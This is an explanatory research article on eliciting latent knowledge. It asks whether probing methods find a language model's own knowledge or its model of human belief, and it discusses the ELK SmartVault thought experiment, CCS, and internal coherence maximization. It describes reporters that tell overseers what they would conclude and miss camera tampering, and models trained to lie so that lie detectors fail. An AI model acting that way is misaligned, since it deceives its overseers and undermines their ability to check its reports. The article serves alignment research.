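# Which becomes more salient in a superhuman language model: its own knowledge or its model of human belief

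## Two things a language model learns: facts, and what people believe about them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, most of it written by people. From that text it learns both facts about the world and what people believe about those facts. The two usually agree, but the difference matters to researchers who try to extract a model's knowledge from its internal workings, because their methods can find either one. These researchers disagree about which will be easier to find in a model that outperforms the people who supervise it.

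The claim that people use only ten percent of their brains is false. Brain scans show activity in every region, even during sleep, and damage to almost any area impairs some ability. Yet the claim appears in a 1936 foreword to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and the plot of the 2014 film *Lucy* is built on it. *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) reports a web survey of American volunteers that included the statement "We only use 10% of our brain." Of 3,045 members of the public, 36% marked it true, as did 33% of educators and 14% of people who had taken many neuroscience courses. The volunteers had all attended college, so the figures are not national estimates, but they show that the false belief is common, and more common in some groups than in others.

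### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each point, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong one.

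A predictor can lower its loss by learning both the correct answer to the brain question and how people answer it. Suppose the text is a transcript of the survey above, and the next token is a member of the public's "true" or "false". A predictor that has learned the survey frequencies gives "true" a probability of 0.36, and its average loss is 0.65. A predictor that relies on neuroscience alone gives "true" a probability of 0.01, and its average loss is 1.66, because its loss is high for every respondent who believes the myth. If the text is instead the answer key to the same survey, the neuroscience predictor has a loss of 0.01 and the frequency predictor 0.45. A model that has both pieces of information and can tell from context which kind of document it is reading does well on both. It does better still if it has learned who believes what, and lowers its probability for "true" when the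 respondent mentions several neuroscience courses.

A model that learns to predict what people write can also learn to repeat their false beliefs. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely on the model's training text, so that the training objective rewards it. The researchers asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version made a remark about glass and reflections, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful on the paper's questions, which fits the idea that they had become better at predicting what people write. However, the researchers had filtered many of the questions by dropping those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and they acknowledged that some questions might exploit other weaknesses.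 They also could not tell whether a model that repeats a superstition "knows" better, because that would require examining the model's internals, and interpretability research in 2021 offered no systematic way to settle the question.

### Activations, features and probes

Between input and output, a language model passes its text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's activations. One can treat the list as a vector, that is, as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. At the last layer the step from activations to prediction is simple:

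P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y))

Here x is the text so far ("He is the"), y is a candidate next token ("king"), emb(x) is the final activation vector, and unemb(y) is a vector the model has learned for that token. The dot product gives each candidate a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A feature is a concept that researchers can measure in a model's activations, and many of them expect a feature to correspond to a direction. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", so adding a fixed vector for gender leads from "king" to "queen". If truth works the same way, true statements lie further along some direction in activation space than false ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that evidence for one feature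 in one model does not carry over to others. Days of the week, for example, form a circle in some models.

The usual tool for finding such a direction is a probe: a small classifier that an investigator trains on a model's activations. A linear probe computes

ŷ = σ(xW + b)

where x is now the activation vector, W holds one weight for each entry, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The investigator supplies examples with known labels, say statements marked true or false, and training finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. Those weights point along a direction. The method flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to ask whether a layer's activations carried such things as sentence length or syntactic category. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a warning from that period that still applies: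 finding information in a network licenses only limited conclusions. A model may carry a piece of information without using it.

A probe's findings also depend on what the investigator thinks to look for. Lee and colleagues describe a test on a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes that looked for black stones and white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes that looked for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. The activations held the board position in both cases, but the black-and-white probes did not match how it was encoded.

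Researchers have used probes to distinguish what is true in a story from what a character believes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave stories to Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps in almond milk while she is busy elsewhere. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained two sets of probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One set predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could predict the truth. On most heads, probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers their accuracy passed 80%. The researchers then shifted the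 activations along the direction for "she believes it and it is false". The model's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on characters who had seen everything fell from 95% to 85%, so these activations affect the model's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports evidence that representations of belief become better and more reliable with model size.

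Noor's story states everything the model needs, so it does not test whether the model keeps its knowledge of the real world separate from what people generally believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It reports two probes, one trained to tell true statements from false ones, and the other to tell falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods that people of that era also recognized as false. The two probe directions were nearly perpendicular, so whether people once believed a statement and whether it is true were nearly unrelated in the activations. The paper adds that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than belief.

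### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, introduced the standard thought experiment for describing the choice between a model's knowledge and its picture of human belief. In it, an AI guards a diamond by running the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge from the predicted footage whether the outcome is good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted outcome they would approve.

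Many of the possible action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. The search may select a sequence in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, and the footage still looks perfect. The predictor's computation must represent the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it could not have predicted what a tampered camera would show.

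An obvious remedy is to ask it. Developers can attach a second output to the predictor, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They would train it on simple episodes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it goes on answering honestly in the hard ones. Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

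- The direct translator reads the predictor's own picture of the situation and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in a robber's pack.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, contrasts facts with what people believe about them by describing two worlds that look identical on camera.

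| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | No |

Every training episode either resembles the upper row or is a theft that people can see. On all of these, the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same loss, so the data do not favour the translator. If the people who label the episodes make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because only the simulator copies their mistakes.

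In another example from the prize results, a robber blocks the camera with a screen playing a film of the undisturbed room, and does so faster on each attempt. The simulator reports a theft as long as the camera records the screen going up. When the screen goes up between two frames, the simulator's answer changes to "the diamond is there", although the robbery is almost the same. The direct translator's answer does not change.

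The split carries over to language models, but a language model already has a model of human belief after pretraining, because it learns to predict human writing. The vault's predictor learns to predict video, so a human simulator would have to build its model of human judgement separately. A language model's human-belief model is the part that predicts what people would say or think is true. The language model's own knowledge consists of the answers its best internal picture of the world supports, whether or not it ever outputs them. A question-answerer built on top of a language model could draw on either.

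### Answers without human labels

Ordinary probing doesn't rely on the model's outputs, but it still relies on people to label the examples. That works as long as they know the answers. In the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, 76% of educators accepted the false claim that individuals learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style. A probe trained on those educators' labels would learn their beliefs, including the mistakes. The problem is worse for a superhuman model, meaning one that is better at a given task than the people who would supervise it. Some systems of 2026 already fit that description on some tasks. On the questions where such a model would be most useful, nobody can write reliable labels.

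Label-free methods try to do without human labels. Burns and colleagues proposed this approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. The method pairs each question with both answers and looks for a direction in the model's activations along which one answer reads as true and the other as false. People still have to supply suitable questions, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, but they don't have to mark which answers are right.

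Human belief passes the same check. A person who thinks we use only ten percent of our brains also denies that we use more, so a feature that tracks this person's opinion flips under negation just as a feature for truth does. Any internal quantity that behaves this way is a truth-like feature, and a model may contain several. The experiments in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) included text that stated the opinion of a character called Alice, and the outputs of the label-free probes matched her opinion. The researchers cautioned that the probes may have detected only whether two sentiment words in the text matched.

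When several features would do, a label-free method tends to return the most prominent, or salient, one. Canavan and colleagues give an example in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They ran a range of methods on LIAR, a collection of statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt specified factual correctness, every method except an ensemble of probes produced answers that agreed better with political leaning. People can easily catch this confusion by comparing the output with both sets of labels. They cannot make that comparison when the competing features are a superhuman model's own knowledge and its model of human belief, and the questions are ones that people cannot answer.

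Whether a language model's own knowledge or its model of human belief is more salient determines which one a label-free method finds. Some researchers expect the model's own knowledge to become more salient as models pass human ability, because a better picture of the world helps with more and more of what a model does. Label-free methods would then let supervisors learn things from a model that they do not already know. Others expect the model of human belief to stay at least as salient, because a language model is trained to predict text that people wrote, however much it knows. The same methods would then return what a well-informed person would conclude, and the error would be hard to notice because the two features agree on nearly every question that people can check.

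## What counts as a model's own belief, as human belief, and as salience

An investigator can look for a model's beliefs in its outputs, in what a probe reads from its activations, or in what its other predictions rely on. These can disagree. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The study sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one because it had never come up, and scored the candidates in three ways.

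| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability that the model generates it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Score from a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

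By default, the model usually answers BMW. When it checks the candidates one by one, Volvo Buses ties with BMW Group. Only the probe, which learned from other questions to tell correct from incorrect answers, ranks both correct answers highest.

### Ranking answers and relying on them

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method. For a question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer ã and count how often the score S puts the correct one higher:

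K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

The Volvo question has two correct and four wrong candidates, so there are eight pairs. K is 3/8 when S is the probability of generating the answer, 5/8 when S is the probability of "True", and 1 when S is the probe. The researchers call knowledge hidden when a score that uses the model's internal computations beats every score that uses only its output probabilities. They ran the comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The probe had the highest K for every model and every kind of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate.

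This shows that a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it has stored, but not that the model believes what the probe reads out. The probe gave Volvo Buses only 0.465, so a yes-or-no reading with a threshold of one half would reject it along with everything else. More generally, a probe can be accurate without reporting what the model believes, because its training rewards only accuracy. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts the market well by reversing every stock tip from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are the opposite of what the uncle thinks, and he keeps buying stocks on his own view. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training and trained it mostly on questions the model already answered correctly. The probe therefore probably did not supply the facts itself,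 but a ranking cannot show whether the model ever uses them.

To close this gap, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate on settled questions that the model had a good chance to learn about. It should be coherent, so that a paraphrase gets the same answer and a negation gets the opposite one. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for statements about cities and statements about numbers. And the model should use it to decide what to output.

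Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann used a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell to train probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for statements labeled true or false. The probes reached 83% on scientific facts they had not trained on, but fell to 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"). Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but stopped doing so when the word "not" appeared.

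To test whether a model uses a representation, an investigator has to intervene on it. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a candidate direction for truth, pushed a model's activations along it, and checked whether the model's true-or-false judgements got worse. A stricter test would look at predictions that depend on a fact, rather than judgements of whether it is true. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an investigator shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches its recommendation from the umbrella to the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief.

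We can define a model's own belief about a question as the answer that its internal state favours over the alternatives, that stays consistent when the question is reworded or negated, and that the model relies on when making predictions about related matters. For the Volvo, the probe's ranking is relevant only to the first condition.

- No model has a belief about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A coherent feature will still give "even" and "odd" opposite values, so coherence cannot show that there is a belief to find.
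- A model may have every fact it needs for an answer without having put them together. The answer counts as its own knowledge, because its picture of the world supports it. But a probe cannot find it until the model works it out, and *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* accordingly lists as a limitation that the method needs a model that actively evaluates the truth of its input.
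- Training can teach a model to state what it does not believe. For *Did you lie?*, researchers trained 13 reasoning models to lie and looked for the contrary belief in the models' written reasoning. They concluded that most earlier models of this kind did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. On their own models, every lie detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse than on models that lied because a prompt told them to. It is hard to say whether the belief had moved inside the model or the detectors had never tracked it.

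### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some researchers think language models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss Emily Bender and colleagues, who describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without reference to meaning, and Murray Shanahan, who argues that a system that only models which words follow which cannot be sensitive to whether they are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Tracking truth can likewise help a model predict text, as it does when the text is the answer key to the brain survey. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue against a related objection, that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

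These replies establish only that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some environments, and they treat whether models have beliefs as a mostly empirical question. The evidence is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against a single uniform representation of truth.

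Label-free methods need only a feature that tracks the world better than people do on the questions where people are wrong, not beliefs in the full human sense. The doubt about uniformity matters more for these methods than the parrot argument does. If a model tracks truth with one feature for cities and another for medicine, a method that searches for a single feature across all subjects may instead find one that represents human opinion, simply because that feature covers every subject.

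### Whose belief counts as human belief

"What people believe" is just as ambiguous. An invented example is the question of how many people died when a flood destroyed part of a small mill town in 1911.

| Whose answer | Deaths | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The average author | 200 | A film made the figure famous, and most web pages repeat it |
| The best-informed author | 43 | A local historian counted names in the burial register |
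| The rater | 60 | The person who grades the model's answers looks in an online encyclopedia |
| A named character | 12 | The mayor in a novel about the flood plays it down |
| The model itself | 47 | The model has also connected the register with the mill's payroll and a hospital ledger from the next town |

A model that has read all this text can produce any of the five numbers, depending on whom it is predicting. The average author's figure is the best guess for the next anniversary article. The rater's figure gets the most approval when people grade answers. The mayor's figure matters only if the prompt mentions him. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* gives a similar example, in which the prompt included a character named Alice and label-free probes reproduced her stated opinion.

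A yes-or-no question sorts these answers into two groups, which depend on the question. If the question is whether more than 50 people died, the answer is yes according to the average author and the rater, and no according to the historian, the mayor and the model's own estimate. An experiment using this question could tell the model's own belief from the rater's, but not from the historian's. Asking whether more than 45 died would separate the model from the historian, but put it on the same side as the film. Whether an item is disputed therefore depends on whose answer is compared with the model's. The best-informed author's belief is the hardest to distinguish from the model's own, because that author and a good model disagree on the fewest questions.

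Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, including being accepted by the scientific community, being believed by most Westerners, and being socially acceptable to assert. The last concerns what people will say, which can differ from what they believe. The mayor, for example, may know the historian's figure but not say it.

The four requirements for belief do not distinguish the model's own beliefs from its representation of other people's. A feature representing historians' opinions would be accurate on settled facts, coherent and fairly uniform, and the model would use it constantly to predict what historians write. The two kinds of feature differ in which predictions depend on them. Suppose the model predicts the death toll given in a newspaper's anniversary article and the number of headstones in the town cemetery dated to the week of the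 deaths. If an investigator alters a feature and only the predicted newspaper figure changes, the feature belongs to the model's representation of human belief. If the predicted headstone count changes, the feature is a better candidate for the model's own belief.

### Five measures of salience

Salience is how readily a method finds a concept in a model. Methods search in different ways, so there are several measures.

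| Measure | How an investigator computes it |
|---|---|
| Linear decodability | Train a linear probe on labels for the concept and record its accuracy on new questions |
| Share of variance | Divide the variance of the activations along the concept's direction by their total variance |
| Length of the simplest decoder | Count the bits that describe the shortest program for reading off the concept, plus the bits that correct its errors |
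| Mutual predictability | Show the model every label but one, take the log-probability it gives the missing label, and add these up over all questions |
| Ease of elicitation by fine-tuning | Train the model on labeled examples and count how many it needs before it answers new questions according to the concept |

A probe can decode a feature accurately even when that feature accounts for very little of the variance in a model's activations. For example, activations might have just two entries, one that is 10 or −10 depending on the topic and one that is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on truth. A linear probe can read truth perfectly from the second entry, which accounts for 0.01% of the variance. A method that looks for the largest variation finds the topic instead.

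The share also depends on how the investigator prepares the data. Burns and colleagues compared a model's activations when a question was answered "Yes" with its activations when the same question was answered "No". The most obvious difference between the two groups is the final word, so they subtracted each group's average activation. The direction of greatest variation in what remained (the top principal component) gave the right answer 70% of the time, averaged over five models. They took this as a sign that truth is salient. Supervised probes on the same activations averaged 84%. For one of the models, GPT-J, the supervised probe got 78% and their main label-free method only 62%, so much of what could be decoded from its activations was hard to find without labels.

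A more complex decoder takes more bits to describe. If the truth direction changes between affirmative and negated sentences, for example, the decoder needs extra bits for a switching rule. Errors also add bits. Specifying which of 1,000 answers a decoder got wrong takes about 722 bits if it fails on 20% of them and about 469 bits if it fails on 10%. Halving the errors therefore shortens the total description if it adds fewer than about 253 bits to the decoder. By this measure, whether truth or human belief is more salient depends on how the model computes them. Human belief has the longer decoder if the model starts from its own view and adds a list of common mistakes, and truth does if the model starts from what people think and adds corrections.

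Fine-tuning draws on everything the model can do with its activations, so it can bring out concepts that no single direction captures. Researchers rely on this kind of salience when they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The number of examples needed also depends on which labels researchers use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that a model had generated for itself with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, using each set as examples in a prompt. The model's own labels always worked better. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely, mistakes included.

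### The loss of contrast-consistent search

The main method of Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search, turns the negation check into a training objective. Let xᵢ⁺ be the statement that answers question i with "Yes" and xᵢ⁻ the one that answers it with "No". A linear probe with weights θ and constant b turns the activations of each statement, after subtraction of the group average, into a probability that the statement is true. Writing pᵢ⁺ and pᵢ⁻ for these two probabilities and n for the number of questions, the loss is

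L(θ, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (pᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ⁻))² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)² ]

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make this loss zero by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes a probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. Always answering 0.5 gives a total loss of 0.25 per question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, and 0.9 for both statements gives 1.45.

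Training pushes the probe towards certainty whether or not the model is certain, since moving its probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the probe's probabilities therefore cannot serve as the model's degrees of confidence. The loss also does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possible accuracies, so no probe could score below 50%.

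Levinstein and Herrmann ran the method on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations. It reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The probe at the last layer gave affirmative sentences 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04. Although the averages had been subtracted, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", which appears in only one sentence of each pair.

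They also argue that consistency cannot single out truth, because for any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks it, is one. This argument is weaker against some alternatives to truth than others. Take a true statement that most people reject. The feature "true and commonly believed" gives zero to the statement, which is unpopular, and zero to its negation, which is false, so its consistency loss is 1. Truth alone and common belief alone both flip under negation, so their loss is zero. Consistency therefore penalizes mixtures of truth and popularity on questions where the two differ, but it cannot distinguish truth from human belief alone.

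### Internal coherence maximization and the poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues add a criterion that can break the tie. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives a set of questions labels that the model itself finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a labeled set D is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i)

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

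Here xᵢ is a question or claim, yᵢ is its label, and P_θ is the probability that the pretrained model, with parameters θ, assigns to that label given all the other labeled examples. P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. I(D) counts contradictions, with c equal to 1 if two labels cannot both hold, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both marked true. The paper describes c as an indicator of consistency, but c must mark contradictions because the score subtracts I(D). α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency, and the researchers started it at 50.

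Trying every possible labeling would take far too long, so the method starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. After each change, it repairs any contradiction the change creates and keeps the result if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The labels false, true, false, true are consistent with each other, and each one helps to predict the others. The reversed labels are also consistent with each other, but they score lower because they conflict with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The wording of the task thus lets the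 score distinguish a set of labels from its reverse, which contrast-consistent search cannot do.

On a benchmark that asks whether solutions to school maths problems are correct, this method reached 77% and contrast-consistent search reached 67%. On comparisons of how helpful and harmless two responses are, they reached 68% and 53%. Most of the method's performance seems to come from predictability. Without the consistency term, its results on the *TruthfulQA* questions were only moderately worse, but on the helpfulness comparisons it almost always gave every example the same label.

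Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentions the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Llama 70B did no better than random guessing, and they concluded that the method cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model.

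The measures of salience give very different results here. Whether a poem contains the word "sun" must be about as easy to decode as anything in a language model. The labels may also be mutually predictable, because a model that sees dozens of examples in which the sun poem wins could infer the rule. The reported accuracy could mean that labels based on ordinary poetic merit scored higher, or that the search never came across the sun rule, since it starts from random labels and nothing in it favours that rule. Either way, training on human text gives a model good reason to associate human belief, unlike the sun rule, with questions about what is true.

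### A margin that can change sign

When two labelings are both consistent and both familiar to the model, the score comes down to the questions on which they differ. Consider an invented set of 100 questions. On 90 of them, the model's own knowledge and its prediction of human belief give the same answer, and the other 10 are disputed. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities. Assume for now that the model predicts the 90 shared labels equally well under either labeling, so that they cancel. The margin in favour of truth is then

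m = Σ over disputed questions of [log P(true label) − log P(human-belief label)]

where the model predicts each label from the rest of its own labeling. Suppose the model gives the disputed labels a probability of 0.70 under the truth labeling and 0.80 under the human-belief labeling. The truth labeling gets 10 · ln 0.70 = −3.57 and the human-belief labeling gets 10 · ln 0.80 = −2.23. Human belief wins by 1.34 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a more capable model gives the true labels 0.85 while the other figure stays at 0.80, truth wins by 0.61 nats.

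| Probability of disputed labels under truth | Under human belief | Margin for truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | −1.34 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.61 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.57 |

We can say a method identifies truth against a given rival if this margin is positive and larger than the random variation in the method's results. If the margin is near zero, the method may return either labeling. If it is clearly negative, the method reliably returns human belief. For contrast-consistent search, the margin between a perfectly sharp truth feature and a perfectly sharp human-belief feature is exactly zero, whatever the model's ability. For internal coherence maximization, the margin can be positive or negative, and it can change as models improve. Improvement alone does not determine which labeling scores higher, because the better model may also have become better at predicting people, as the last row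 of the table shows.

The assumption about the shared questions is also fragile. In the real method, the model predicts each shared label from a context that includes the disputed ones, so the shared labels can be slightly easier to predict under one labeling than under the other. With 90 shared questions, an advantage for human belief of only 0.007 nats per question, roughly the difference between probabilities of 0.900 and 0.906, would cancel the margin of 0.61. The search also has to change ten labels one at a time to move from one labeling to the other, and the mixed labelings in between may score worse than either. A search that starts near human belief can therefore stay there even when truth has the higher score.

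## The argument that the model's own knowledge becomes easier to find

Collin Burns, lead author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued in December 2022 that label-free methods could one day recover what a superhuman model believes. He guessed that models at the time represented little more than "what a human would say" about a statement. He expected a superhuman successor to also represent what the model itself thinks is true. His example was a model that learns from dated news articles and becomes very good at predicting future ones. It would understand the world better than its developers, who would not know how to access that knowledge.

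This guess limits what experiments on existing models can show. Contrast-consistent search found many correct answers, but informed people also get those questions right, so a feature for human opinion would do just as well. Burns accepted this and said his results were not evidence about how future models represent truth when people don't know the answer. His argument about superhuman models rests on six premises, which he offered as a rough sketch and expected to be partly wrong.

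| Premise | What Burns claimed |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | If a prompt lists hard questions that the model can answer and people cannot, each with its correct answer, the model will answer the next such question correctly |
| Claim 2 | A model that does this must represent whether a statement is true |
| Hypothesis 1 | The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features |
| Hypothesis 2 | Researchers can find all of them |
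| Hypothesis 3 | One of them is the model's own view of what is true |
| Hypothesis 4 | Researchers can work out which one without labels |

He also assumed that the model does not try to hide its representations.

### Continuing a list of correct answers

Burns thought Claim 1 quite likely to hold, either by default or after a small change in training. A good predictor infers what kind of author is writing and continues the text as that author would. If every answer so far has been correct, it should predict that the next one will be correct too, provided it knows the answer.

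Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the model assigns probabilities to two possible authors. One is a well-informed person who can only guess on these questions, and so is right half the time. The other is a truthful superhuman author who is right 95% of the time. The training text contains almost nothing by such an author, so the odds start at a million to one against it. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After 10 correct answers, the odds are still about 1,600 to 1 against the superhuman author. After 22 they slightly favour it, and after 30 they are about 230 to 1 in its favour. If the odds start at a trillion to one against, it takes 44 correct answers to reach even odds. Burns suggested wording the prompt so that the model assigns such an author a substantial probability from the start, which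 would reduce the number needed.

This prompt needs the correct answers, so nobody could write it today for questions that people cannot answer. Burns used it as a thought experiment to show that the model has the ability. Substituting people's best guesses would not work, because each wrong answer divides the odds that the author is superhuman by ten (0.05/0.5).

Easy questions with known answers don't solve this problem either. A well-informed person gets them right as reliably as a superhuman author does, so correct answers barely change the odds between the two. Training on easy questions may still lead a model to answer hard ones truthfully, but only for some other reason, such as truth being the simplest thing the answers have in common. Canavan and colleagues warn that features more salient than truth, such as political leaning, are likely to mislead both this easy-to-hard training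 and label-free methods.

### From a correct continuation to a feature for truth

Claim 2 follows from how the model recognizes the superhuman author. The model has to compare each answer in the prompt with what it takes to be true, so it must compute whether the answer is true. Burns compared this with sentiment, where a model predicting the rest of a film review benefits from representing whether the reviewer liked the film. Researchers have found simple features for sentiment, and Burns expected future models to represent truth in much the same way.

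One reader of Burns's argument doubted that training would push a model that far. A feature for the worldview of the most accurate authors might predict text just as well as a feature for truth, and it would include any mistakes they share. Burns agreed that this was probably right in many settings, but replied that truth improves predictions in at least some, such as the prompt in Claim 1, and that this might be enough.

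However, the argument only shows that a model computes truth when something in the text makes this useful. A model could do so after reading 30 correct superhuman answers and still compute only human opinion when it reads an ordinary question. Burns allowed for this by concluding that either a superhuman model will represent the truth of statements by default, including statements that no person can judge, or developers will easily be able to make it do so, for instance by prompting. He also thought it easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to say whether it is, and a probe requires only that the model consider it.

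*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and co-authors) tested how much the prompt affects methods that look for a model's knowledge without using labels. The methods were applied to activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The plain prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. A second prompt first introduced a Professor Smith, who was told to take every question literally and not to fall for common myths. A third kept these instructions but left out the professor. Both longer prompts gave better accuracy than the plain one, especially for two of the methods, one that looks only for clusters and one that looks only for the direction of greatest variation. On two other models the differences were less systematic.

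Farquhar and his co-authors concluded that the methods respond to irrelevant details, since an instruction to read literally should not change what a model knows. But the result also fits Burns's expectation that a prompt can make truth easier to find. Even so, a supervisor could not use the result to choose a prompt for questions that nobody can answer, because the researchers needed the answer key to see that the longer prompts were better.

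### Reporting the truth or minimizing the loss

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the report on eliciting latent knowledge, accepted Claim 1, and Claim 2 if "represent" is read loosely enough. He objected that a model can represent something in a form that is hard to read. He asked whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". When people supply the labels, minimizing the loss means answering as the human simulator does.

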